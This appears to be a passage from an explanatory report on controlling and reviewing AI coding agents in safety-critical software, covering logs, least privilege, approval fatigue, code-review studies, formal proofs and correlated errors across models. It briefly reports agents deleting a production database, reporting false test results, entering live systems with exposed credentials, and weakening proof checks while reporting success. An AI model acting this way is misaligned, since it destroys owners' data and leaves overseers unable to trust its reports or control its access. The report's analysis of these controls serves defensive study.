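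Agents often leave a better record of what happened than people do, provided that the system logs their commands. Crane could publish the exact command within about a day. Lu, by contrast, erased data from his laptop so that forensic software could not recover it, and Volkswagen employees destroyed documents, although the company later recovered many of them.

An agent's own explanation is much less reliable than a log. The PocketOS agent's later statement, which Crane calls a confession, is text the model generated in response to his question, and it may not describe what caused the deletion. The Replit agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data, and Navneet and Chandra report that it also produced false test results. They recommend audit records that nobody can alter. The records also need to be stored where the agent can't access them, since the 48,218 files reportedly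 included the project's change history.

Even a good log helps only if someone reads it. In October 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, reported that AI agents running research and evaluation tasks had used exposed credentials to enter the live systems of Indian organisations. None of those organisations had noticed the intrusions, which the AI developers found in their own reviews, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

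### Which controls work for both?

The same controls can limit a careless programmer, a saboteur and a coding agent. The table shows how a manufacturer might apply them to an infusion pump.

| Control | Example on a pump project | Does a person have to approve each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent working on the display can edit the display code but not the dose limits | No, an engineer sets the permissions in advance |
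| Separation of author and approver | Whoever changes the dose calculation cannot also release it | Yes, if the approver is a person |
| Short-lived credentials | Access to the code expires after an hour | No |
| Signed changes | The build computer rejects code without a signature from an authorised key | Only if the signature stands for a person's approval |
| Isolation | The agent's computer has no connection to pumps in hospitals | No |

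Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. It would have helped at PocketOS if the token had been limited to changing web addresses. It is difficult to apply because someone has to know in advance what the task requires, and wide access is more convenient. Least privilege also does not help when the dangerous action is part of the job. For example, an agent that has to edit the dose calculation can get it wrong without exceeding its permissions.

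Separating the author from the approver protects against sabotage by one person, such as Lu, but it failed at Volkswagen because the supervisors wanted the software. The approver needs to be independent enough to refuse. An agent that can use its supervisor's account can approve its own change, which defeats the separation. A second agent that runs on the same model is a weaker approver because it may have the same faults as the first.

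Short-lived credentials reduce the number of forgotten passwords that an agent or an intruder can find. The PocketOS token would have been useless if it had expired when Crane finished with the web addresses. Railway now offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. But a token that expires after an hour can still be misused within that hour, and the deletion took nine seconds.

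A signed change carries a digital signature, a value calculated from the change and a secret key. The build computer can use it to check which key signed the change and whether anyone has altered it since. This check would stop an intruder who has no key from adding code to a pump's software. It would not have stopped Lu if he had signed with his own key, because a valid signature does not show whether the code is safe. Agents should have their own keys, because if an agent signs with an engineer's key, investigators cannot tell which of them made the change.

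Isolating the running system, as Replit did with separate databases, protects it even when other controls fail, because whoever writes the code has no route to it. Backups need isolation too; PocketOS lost its backups along with its data. In safety-critical work, the stored test results and the computer that builds the final software also need protection. An agent that can edit test results could make an unsafe pump look safe without changing the pump's code.

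### How does human approval fail?

Of these controls, requiring someone other than the author to approve a change depends most on a person's judgement at the time. Companies often similarly require agents to get a person's approval before running a risky command. This safeguard gets weaker as the number of requests grows.

Suppose a hypothetical agent asks an engineer for permission 200 times a day, and 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. In a five-day week, the engineer will see about one dangerous request among 999 harmless ones. Reviewing each request for one minute would take more than three hours a day, so the engineer will be tempted to approve them in a few seconds. Every harmless request makes approval seem safer. Such quick approval is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Navneet and Chandra similarly warn that AI often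 generates code faster than people can review it thoroughly.

An attentive approver can also lack the information needed to decide. The PocketOS command identified the storage volume only by a string of letters and digits beginning "3d2c42fb". If Cursor had shown Crane that command and asked for permission, he could not have told from it whether the volume belonged to staging or production. A useful request would have named the production database and warned that its backups would be deleted too. That information should come from the hosting system, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging will repeat the mistake in its request.

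Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That seems reasonable for rare, irreversible actions, but a text message for every edited file would soon become routine as well. Railway's website reduces the number of decisions by grouping changes so that a customer can review them together before they take effect. The delay before deletion lets the customer correct a bad approval afterwards.

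This kind of delay works for data but often not for machinery. If an agent opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant, nobody can restore the previous state from a backup, and waiting 48 hours to close a valve could be dangerous. Plant operators therefore have more reason than web companies to keep coding agents disconnected from running equipment and to retain mechanical safeguards that software cannot override.

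## How many faults do human reviewers catch?

In the most direct recent test, people working with a coding agent found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults in its code, or 39%. Most of those who missed a fault were confident that the code was right. The tasks were short Python functions in a laboratory. Participants did not check human-written code with the same faults, so we can't tell from this test whether they would check a colleague's work any better.

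### Two practices called review

Engineers use the word "review" for two quite different activities. The older one is the formal code inspection that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. It had six stages, which Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, lists as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. For an infusion pump's dose calculation, the stages might go like this:

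1. Someone chooses the code and the inspectors.
2. The author explains the design to them.
3. Each inspector reads the code and its requirements alone.
4. The inspectors meet, go through the code together and record the faults.
5. The author repairs the faults.
6. Someone checks the repairs.

This was expensive and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort.

Most companies now use a lighter process, often called modern code review. A programmer submits a change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads the changed lines, comments, and approves the change or asks for corrections. The programmer then merges the approved change into the main code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites an average of 3.2 hours of reviewing a week at Google and 6.4 hours among open-source developers, who estimated their own time.

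The lighter process makes some faults harder to see. Suppose a change makes a pump's pressure sensor update less often. The changed lines may look harmless, because the code that relies on fresh readings is in a file that did not change. An inspector who had read the whole component and its requirements would have a better chance of noticing the fault. The size of this advantage is unclear, because none of the studies described here tested both practices on the same code, and Monperrus gives the cost of formal inspection but no detection rate.

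### What reviewers comment on

Two studies at Microsoft raised doubts about how many serious faults the lighter process finds. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers reviewed code largely to find defects, but that most of their comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about what the code was meant to do. Czerwonka and colleagues (2015) concluded that reviews there did not find deep faults in a program's logic and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Monperrus summarises both studies to argue against mandatory human review, so he has a reason to stress what reviewers miss.

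Other research suggests the same, though. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Beller and colleagues in which only 15% of the changes resulting from reviews were functional. Most of the rest improved the code's structure or documentation.

These shares don't show what proportion of the faults reviewers caught. If a review of a pump's alarm code leads to 20 changes and three of them repair faults, the functional share is 15%. The reviewers caught every fault if the code contained only three, but a tenth of them if it contained 30. To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many faults the code contained, so they usually plant them.

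Comments about clarity can also prevent later accidents. If a reviewer had asked why some variables in the Ariane 4 software were unprotected, they would not have found a fault in it, but a written answer might have warned the engineers who reused the code for Ariane 5.

### Catching faults in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an agent's code and recorded how people responded. Their 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six tasks, and the agent wrote one function per task. The code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input.

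The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The table shows how often they fixed the hidden faults.

| Group | Hidden faults fixed |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing their earlier results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
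| Beginners (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
| Hardest task | 8% |
| Easiest task | 75% |

Engineers at a brake manufacturer would presumably be closest to the advanced group, which still missed more than 40% of the faults, although its seven members are too few for a precise figure. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Detection rates differed more between the easiest and hardest tasks than between beginners and advanced programmers, so any single rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Some participants may have noticed a problem without managing to fix it, which the study counts as a miss.

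Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the fault in place. Even a sincere signature from an engineer on a change may be similarly uninformative. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the fault and 3.5 when they did not.

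When the tests failed, participants readily recognised that the code was faulty. A visible failure may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Over the whole session, participants did no better after a visible failure than before it.

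### Reading time and the size of a change

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the fault after they had found it, rather than slower reading. An earlier eye-tracking study cited by Khojah and colleagues found that people who looked at the faulty lines for longer found more bugs. Neither study set the reading speed, so they can't show how many more faults a reviewer would catch by slowing down.

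A reviewer with ten minutes has 12 seconds per line for a 50-line change and 1.2 seconds per line for a 500-line change. Larger changes also contain more possible interactions to check, since ten functions can interact in 45 pairs and twenty in 190. A coding agent can produce 500 lines about as easily as 50, so a manufacturer that wants careful review will probably have to limit the size of changes.

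### Is this automation bias?

The missed faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment look like automation bias, but they may simply have been hard to find, whoever wrote the code. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show reviewers identical faulty code, lead half of them to believe that a colleague wrote it, and count the faults each group finds. Two experiments from 2026 came close, but neither counted the faults that reviewers found.

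Khojah and colleagues gave 32 software practitioners four Python files with planted faults and tracked their eye movements. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones, so that some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without. The label made participants look longer, by about 15 seconds or 60% for one complex 25-line passage, but made little difference for very short ones. Their eyes moved in steps of the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they did not read labelled code in finer detail, although several had said that they reviewed AI-generated code more thoroughly.

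In the second, much larger experiment, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted faults (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 2026). A sentence in the description stated whether the author had used AI. This sentence had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote, but the researchers could not tell how many participants had noticed it. Some engineers wrote no comments on code with planted faults, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

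Earlier studies summarised by Butler and colleagues found that labels made reviewers more suspicious. In one, engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than patches labelled as human-made. In another, at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated colleagues who used AI as 9% less competent, but only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves marked them down. Almost all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, which may explain why the label did not affect them.

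So there is little sign that the words "AI-generated" make people careless. An AI tool's repeated success seems a more likely cause. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking a tool's work at first, then handing tasks over once it was doing well. A label in a half-hour experiment can't reproduce the effect of months of correct output, but it can redirect attention. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written a patch. That would be a poor strategy if the same model had written both the code and the tests.

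A senior author's name had a clearer effect than the AI label. The Microsoft engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when its author appeared to be a principal engineer rather than a beginner. If a senior engineer submits an agent's code, reviewers may therefore credit it with expertise that did not go into writing it.

### Who reviews AI-generated code in real projects?

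Participants in laboratory studies had to look at the code, but many changes in public projects have no human reviewer. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 AI-written changes with 5,574 human-written ones from the same public projects. They counted at least one human reviewer on about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

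Review is more common in organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so the people who used AI most may simply have worked in ways that attracted less review. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which suggests reviewers paid less attention to each line.

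However, comment counts are ambiguous evidence. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' changes faster than human ones on average, but wrote more comments on changes from four of the five agents than on human changes. The extra comments could reflect careful reading or worse code. Public projects are also a poor guide to how brake controller code is reviewed, since volunteers run many of them and can merge their own changes without anyone else's approval.

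### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how growing output affects review comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of changes rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, of about 1.46 times, to AI use itself.

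The company's total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
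| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, which understates the increase in changes without one because the total also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, 61 received no written human comment. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 245 of them received none, four times as many as at the start.

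A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, especially if the change is simple. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers were not approving them all without scrutiny. But reviewers had twice as many changes to read, and the changes were longer, so they probably spent less time on each line.

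### What a flat revert rate can hide

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused a problem, so one might expect more reverts if reviewers were letting many more faults through.

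But the revert rate depends on how many faults the submitted code contains as well as on how many of them reviewers catch. Suppose 100 changes used to contain ten faults, of which reviewers caught six and developers later reverted the other four. Now suppose that agents run more tests before submitting code, so that 100 changes contain only five faults, and that tired reviewers catch one of them. Developers again revert four. The revert rate is the same, although the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. The revert rate could also stay the same if review worked as well as it used to, so a flat rate doesn't show whether review has got worse.

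Revert counts also miss faults that no one has noticed. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's software went unnoticed from February to July 2024, so a revert count in March would have missed it. Developers often repair the faults they do find with a new change instead of undoing the old one. In a check for such repairs by He and colleagues, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change. The researchers consider this check coarse because they could not see whether a fix touched the same files.

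The company sells customer support software over the internet, so it can undo a bad change centrally. A manufacturer with pumps in hundreds of hospitals cannot do this, and a pump's fault may appear only in conditions that occur once in several years. Revert rates would therefore be even less informative about safety-critical software.

### Surveys of production incidents

Counts of failures in running systems would be better evidence if someone collected them consistently, but the available figures mostly come from vendors. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running systems. The survey reported that AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as human-written code that colleagues had reviewed. A large majority of the organisations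 surveyed reported at least one failure linked to AI-generated code in the previous six months.

New Relic has an interest in the result, since more failures mean more demand for monitoring. Most teams surveyed said they often released AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so the figure compares reviewed human code with AI-generated code that often had no such review. The difference may come more from review than from whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

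Another weakness of the majority figure is that AI now writes the bulk of the code at most of the companies, so most would have had a failure linked to AI code even if it were slightly better than human code. The answers also came from company leaders, who may not know who wrote the lines that failed. The same leaders rated AI-generated code higher in quality than their own engineers' work.

### How many faults escape?

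If reviewers catch a smaller share of faults as output grows, the number that escape can rise faster than output. The numbers in this example are invented, because He and colleagues did not measure how many faults reviewers caught. Suppose a team's changes contain 100 faults in a year and reviewers catch 60, so 40 escape. The team then adopts AI and doubles its output, which brings the total to 200 faults if each change contains as many as before. If the overloaded reviewers catch only 40% of them, 120 escape, three times the earlier number.

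At the lower catch rate, 60% of faults escape, so to get back to 40 escaped faults, the year's changes could contain only about 67 faults in total. With twice as many changes, that is about a third of the original number of faults per change. The table shows the same calculation for other catch rates.

| Catch rate after output doubles | Escaped faults if AI-generated code has as many faults per change | Faults per change needed to break even, compared with before |
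|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | The same |
| 60% | 80 | One half |
| 40% | 120 | One third |
| 20% | 160 | One quarter |

The break-even fraction is the old escape rate divided by the product of the new escape rate and the factor by which output grows. Here that is 0.4 ÷ (0.6 × 2), or one third.

It is unknown whether current models meet this standard. In the large comparison of C functions described earlier, the AI model with the fewest high-severity warnings had 44% as many per function as the human programmers. That would be enough if reviewers still caught 60% of faults, but not if they caught 40%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the model's functions were much shorter and may have done less.

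The break-even point also depends on what a company does with the extra output. If it adds twice as many features to the same pump, the patient is exposed to all the escaped faults, and the one-third figure applies. If it builds the same pump in half the time, the number of changes in the finished product stays the same. To break even, AI-generated code could then have at most two thirds of the original faults per change, because if 60% of 67 faults escape review, the total is again 40. A manufacturer that used the time saved to review more carefully could keep the catch rate at 60% and would not need to reduce faults per change.

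Like fault density, the calculation treats every fault as equally serious. If reviewers catch mostly minor faults, as their comments suggest, the 40 they miss may include nearly all the ones that could injure someone. A more useful measure for a pump would be how many planted faults of this kind reviewers catch.

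## Can tests, proofs and AI reviewers take the place of reading the code?

Tests, static analysis and formal verification can catch faults that a reviewer would miss, and they apply the same checks to every change. But tests compare the code with expected answers, static analysis compares it with known bad patterns, and formal verification compares it with a written specification. If these are wrong or incomplete, dangerous code can pass. AI reviewers can look for a wider range of problems, but in a recent test even the best found only about a third of known faults, and they may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the code.

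### One function and three kinds of check

Suppose a nurse enters a dose in milligrams an hour, and an infusion pump has to convert it into a flow rate. The program divides the dose by the strength of the solution, and the rate must never exceed 50 millilitres an hour. A programmer or a model might write:

```c
/* dose in mg/h, strength in mg/ml, result in ml/h */
int infusion_rate(int dose, int strength)
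{
    int rate = dose / strength;
    if (rate > 50) rate = 50;
    return rate;
}
```

This function has two faults. If the strength is 0, perhaps because nobody has entered it yet, the division can crash the program. C also drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another. For a dose of 9 and a strength of 5, the correct rate is 1.8, but the function returns 1, so the patient gets 44% too little. For a dose of 4 at the same strength, the function returns 0 and the pump delivers nothing.

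A test runs the code on one input and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose one test expects a rate of 20 for a dose of 100 and a strength of 5, another expects 50 for a dose of 1,000 and the same strength, and both pass. The function works for those two inputs, but neither test checks how it handles fractions, because both doses divide evenly by 5. With whole-number doses from 0 to 1,000 and strengths from 0 to 100, a computer could quickly run all 101,101 combinations, but someone would have to supply the right answer for each. Two more inputs with 1,000 possible values each would raise the number of combinations to about 100 billion.

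Static analysis needs no expected answers. A tool would probably warn that the strength could be 0, because division by zero is a well-known pattern. It usually wouldn't warn about the lost fraction, because whole-number division is legal and often intended.

Formal verification covers every input. An engineer might specify that if the dose is at least 0 and the strength is above 0, the result is between 0 and 50. The prover then checks that the function meets this specification and that every part of the program that calls it supplies a strength above 0. This prevents the crash. But a function that always returned 0 would meet the same specification, and a pump running it would never deliver any drug.

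A fuller specification could require the rate times the strength to be within 5% of the dose, unless the limit applies. The prover would then reject the code, perhaps giving 9 and 5 as a counterexample. But if the engineer copied the formula `dose / strength` into the specification, with the same whole-number division, the prover would accept the code.

| Fault | The two tests | Static analysis | Proof of no run-time errors | Proof against a full specification |
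|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strength can be 0 | Miss it | Often warns | Catches it | Catches it |
| The fraction is lost | Miss it | Usually misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the specification covers fractions |
| The code has a limit of 500 instead of 50 | Catch it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The requirement gives 50, but this drug is unsafe above 20 | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

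Each kind of check misses different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a pipeline that applies several checks to AI-generated C++. The code has to compile and pass static analysis and unit tests before it goes into a driving simulator, and the model tries again after each failure. The pipeline hides the details of failed unit tests to keep the model from writing code just to pass them. Kirchner and Knoll demonstrated the pipeline on adaptive cruise control, which is closer to safety-critical work than most examples, but one function in a simulator is weak evidence about other software.

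### An experiment with 49,280 proof obligations

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an attempt to rely mainly on proof. Tobias Philipp, who works at the German IT security company secunet, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada that tools can analyse mathematically. The software included encryption methods, programs for secure network connections and a messaging client.

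The tool GNATprove turns SPARK code and its specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all hold for the code to meet the specification. For `infusion_rate`, one obligation would be that the strength is never 0 at the division, and another that the result never exceeds 50.

The agent started from a description or a published standard. It wrote tests, a specification and the code, then ran the tests and the prover. GNATprove flagged any obligation it could not prove, often with an input that violated it, and the agent tried again. For a few obligations too hard for the automatic tools, the agent wrote a proof for a second prover to check. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. Philipp began with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

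GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations for about 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations belonged to one component, for which a person wrote both the code and the specification. Philipp also ran 1,600 tests.

The total shows little about how much GNATprove proved for each component. For some well-understood encryption methods, it proved that the code computed the right result. For the network protocols and the newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, it proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. The faulty `infusion_rate` would also be proved free of run-time errors if its callers guaranteed a strength above 0.

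The proofs also took little human time. For an encryption method called FrodoKEM, a junior developer had needed about six weeks (240 working hours) to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, one-fortieth as long. Philipp reduces the ratio from 40 to about 20 after counting time for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. He calls the comparison only illustrative, since it is a single case. An experienced developer might have been faster than the junior one, and proving that the code computed the right result would probably have taken both of them longer.

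The agents sometimes weakened a check and then reported success, so a person still had to look at what they had actually proved.

### Two faults that survived the proofs

One fault was in the agent's FrodoKEM code, which packs a message into a list of numbers. The number of bits that go in each depends on the security setting, called a parameter set. The agent's code always used two bits, which is correct for the smallest parameter set and wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest set, but the tests for the larger sets exposed the fault. Similarly, `infusion_rate` works for every dose that divides evenly, so a tester who tried only such doses would find nothing wrong.

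The other fault was in the agent's program for SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Both computers calculate encryption keys from the same four values, which they must combine in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. Again GNATprove proved every obligation, and the two computers appeared to connect normally, because that stage did not use the new keys. The first encrypted message then failed. Philipp found the fault by connecting the program to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program that other people had written. If he had connected two copies of the agent's program, both would probably have made the same swap, and the encrypted messages between them would have worked.

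Philipp concludes that proof could not have found either fault. This is true of the proofs he ran with GNATprove, which showed only that the two components had no run-time errors. But the prover would have rejected the code if someone had correctly specified the order of the four values. He suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can read, which would reduce the risk of an agent misreading the standard. A standards body could not supply most of the specification for a pump, however, because it depends on the manufacturer's design.

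This was security software, not certified safety software, and the SSH program was a prototype. A pump has to detect failed sensors and respond within fixed times, which these proofs did not cover. The proofs concern the source code, and Philipp used a compiler that nobody has formally verified, so a compiler error could still produce a faulty program. Still, the experiment makes it harder to argue that formal verification is too expensive for all but the most critical code. Philipp also reports that Apple found a defect when it formally verified two encryption methods in its software library.

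### Can a tool check the specification?

If proof replaces reading the code, more depends on the specification. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) goes further than Philipp and proposes that engineers stop reading code and proofs and review only the specification. Automatic checks would first reject some bad specifications, such as those with conditions that no input can meet. For example, any code would satisfy a specification that promised a correct rate only when the strength was both above 0 and below 0.

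Another check is to deliberately break the code, for example by changing the limit from 50 to 500, and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak, because it doesn't mention the limit. But a specification that gives the wrong limit still passes both checks.

Hickey's paper describes a design and does not test whether products built this way are safe. It cites one measurement of cost, in which having an agent specify and verify its own code cost more for all five software components, up to about 2.9 times as much. This doesn't contradict the savings Philipp reported, because he compared an agent's proof with a person's, while the measurement in Hickey's paper compares an agent's work with and without proof.

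### Where do the expected answers come from?

The official FrodoKEM tests and OpenSSH caught what the agent had missed because other people had written them. Tests written by the author of the code are weaker. Suppose the author of `infusion_rate` believes that whole numbers are accurate enough and adds a test with a dose of 9, a strength of 5 and an expected answer of 1. The test will pass because of the fault and fail when someone repairs the function.

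An author can also leave out the test that matters. Someone who did not think of a strength of 0 while writing the function will probably not think of it while testing. This applies to human programmers and AI models alike, but a model that writes tests by reading the code may also work out what the function returns and record that as the expected answer. Such tests can detect later changes in the code's behaviour, but they don't show that the original behaviour was right. Philipp warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both its code and its tests, and he did not separately audit the tests his agents wrote.

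For the pump, a pharmacist could calculate the expected rates by hand from real prescriptions, without reading any code. Some of the rates would not be whole numbers, and those would reveal the fault at once.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

A manufacturer could also ask three teams to write `infusion_rate` and have the pump use the rate that at least two versions agree on. Engineers call this N-version programming. It can fail when versions share a mistake, called a common-mode fault. For example, two versions that both drop the fraction will outvote the correct one.

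*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

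Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in a million. To work out how often several versions should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson first calculated the probability that none fails on a given input. If the versions fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, this is:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

They calculated the chance that two or more versions fail together by subtracting from 1 the probability that none fails and the probability that exactly one fails. Their figures imply about 126 such cases in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight of the 27 versions failed together.

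The programmers had made similar mistakes without any contact with each other. For example, when the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests may remove the more individual mistakes and leave the shared ones.

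### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the program was too small, that the experiment's student programmers had followed no proper development method and that 200 tests were too few. They believed that programmers using better methods would have removed most of the faults. They also claimed that their own experiments had given different results.

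Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. They wrote that the students had tested their programs before the 200 tests, which only decided whether a version could enter the experiment. The versions also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. More importantly, Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent. A later study led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part, tested this on 20 other programs and also found that failures were not independent.

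They also doubted that more testing would solve the problem. If programmers tend to overlook a particular case, the people who write their tests probably will too. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made several versions fail together.

The reply is convincing on the main point, because the critics had no measurements showing independent failures. Their objection about size is fairer. The programs averaged 554 lines and students wrote all of them, so the tenfold excess can't be applied to a flight control system. Knight and Leveson did not claim it could, or that voting was useless. In their experiment, groups of three versions failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 times for a single version.

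Engineers had hoped that several versions of a program together could reach a reliability that nobody can demonstrate by testing. Knight and Leveson note that the US aviation authority's requirement for critical systems in airliners amounts to no more than one failure in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of this, which is around 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, also concludes that statistical testing can't demonstrate such reliability, and adds that experiments can't establish that versions fail independently at this level either.

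### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. The study combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but the others often failed on the same inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs made this mistake, in all three languages and from several companies' agents. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419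 inputs.

Voting still helped. The table compares the average number of failures per million inputs in the two experiments.

| Authors | Single version | Three versions with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | About 700 | About 40 |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 |

A single AI-generated version failed about half as often as a student's, but a group of three AI-generated versions failed about three times as often as a group of three student versions. The comparison is rough, because the random inputs differed and one poor program accounts for more than half of the AI failures. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have learned from earlier solutions. Even so, the table shows why a manufacturer can't judge a set of programs by testing each one alone.

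### How often do different models make the same errors?

The largest measurements of how often models make the same mistakes come from outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Switching to a better model may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more likely to match those of other models.

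Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A model reviewing `infusion_rate` could likewise accept the use of whole numbers if it would have used them too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by models from three companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

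Some evidence about code, however, suggests that models differ in the errors they make. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that the types of error varied strongly between models and languages. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models tend to produce different types of bug on the same task, although these often overlap with common human mistakes.

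These findings may be compatible. Nogueira and colleagues counted errors that stopped a program from compiling or made it fail while running, and a coding agent would notice many of these. Ron and colleagues studied the errors that remained after a program had compiled and passed 200 tests. Varied errors may be easier to remove, as Knight and Leveson suggested about human programmers. If so, the faults that reach a second checker are more likely to be ones it shares with the author.

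### What does a second checker add?

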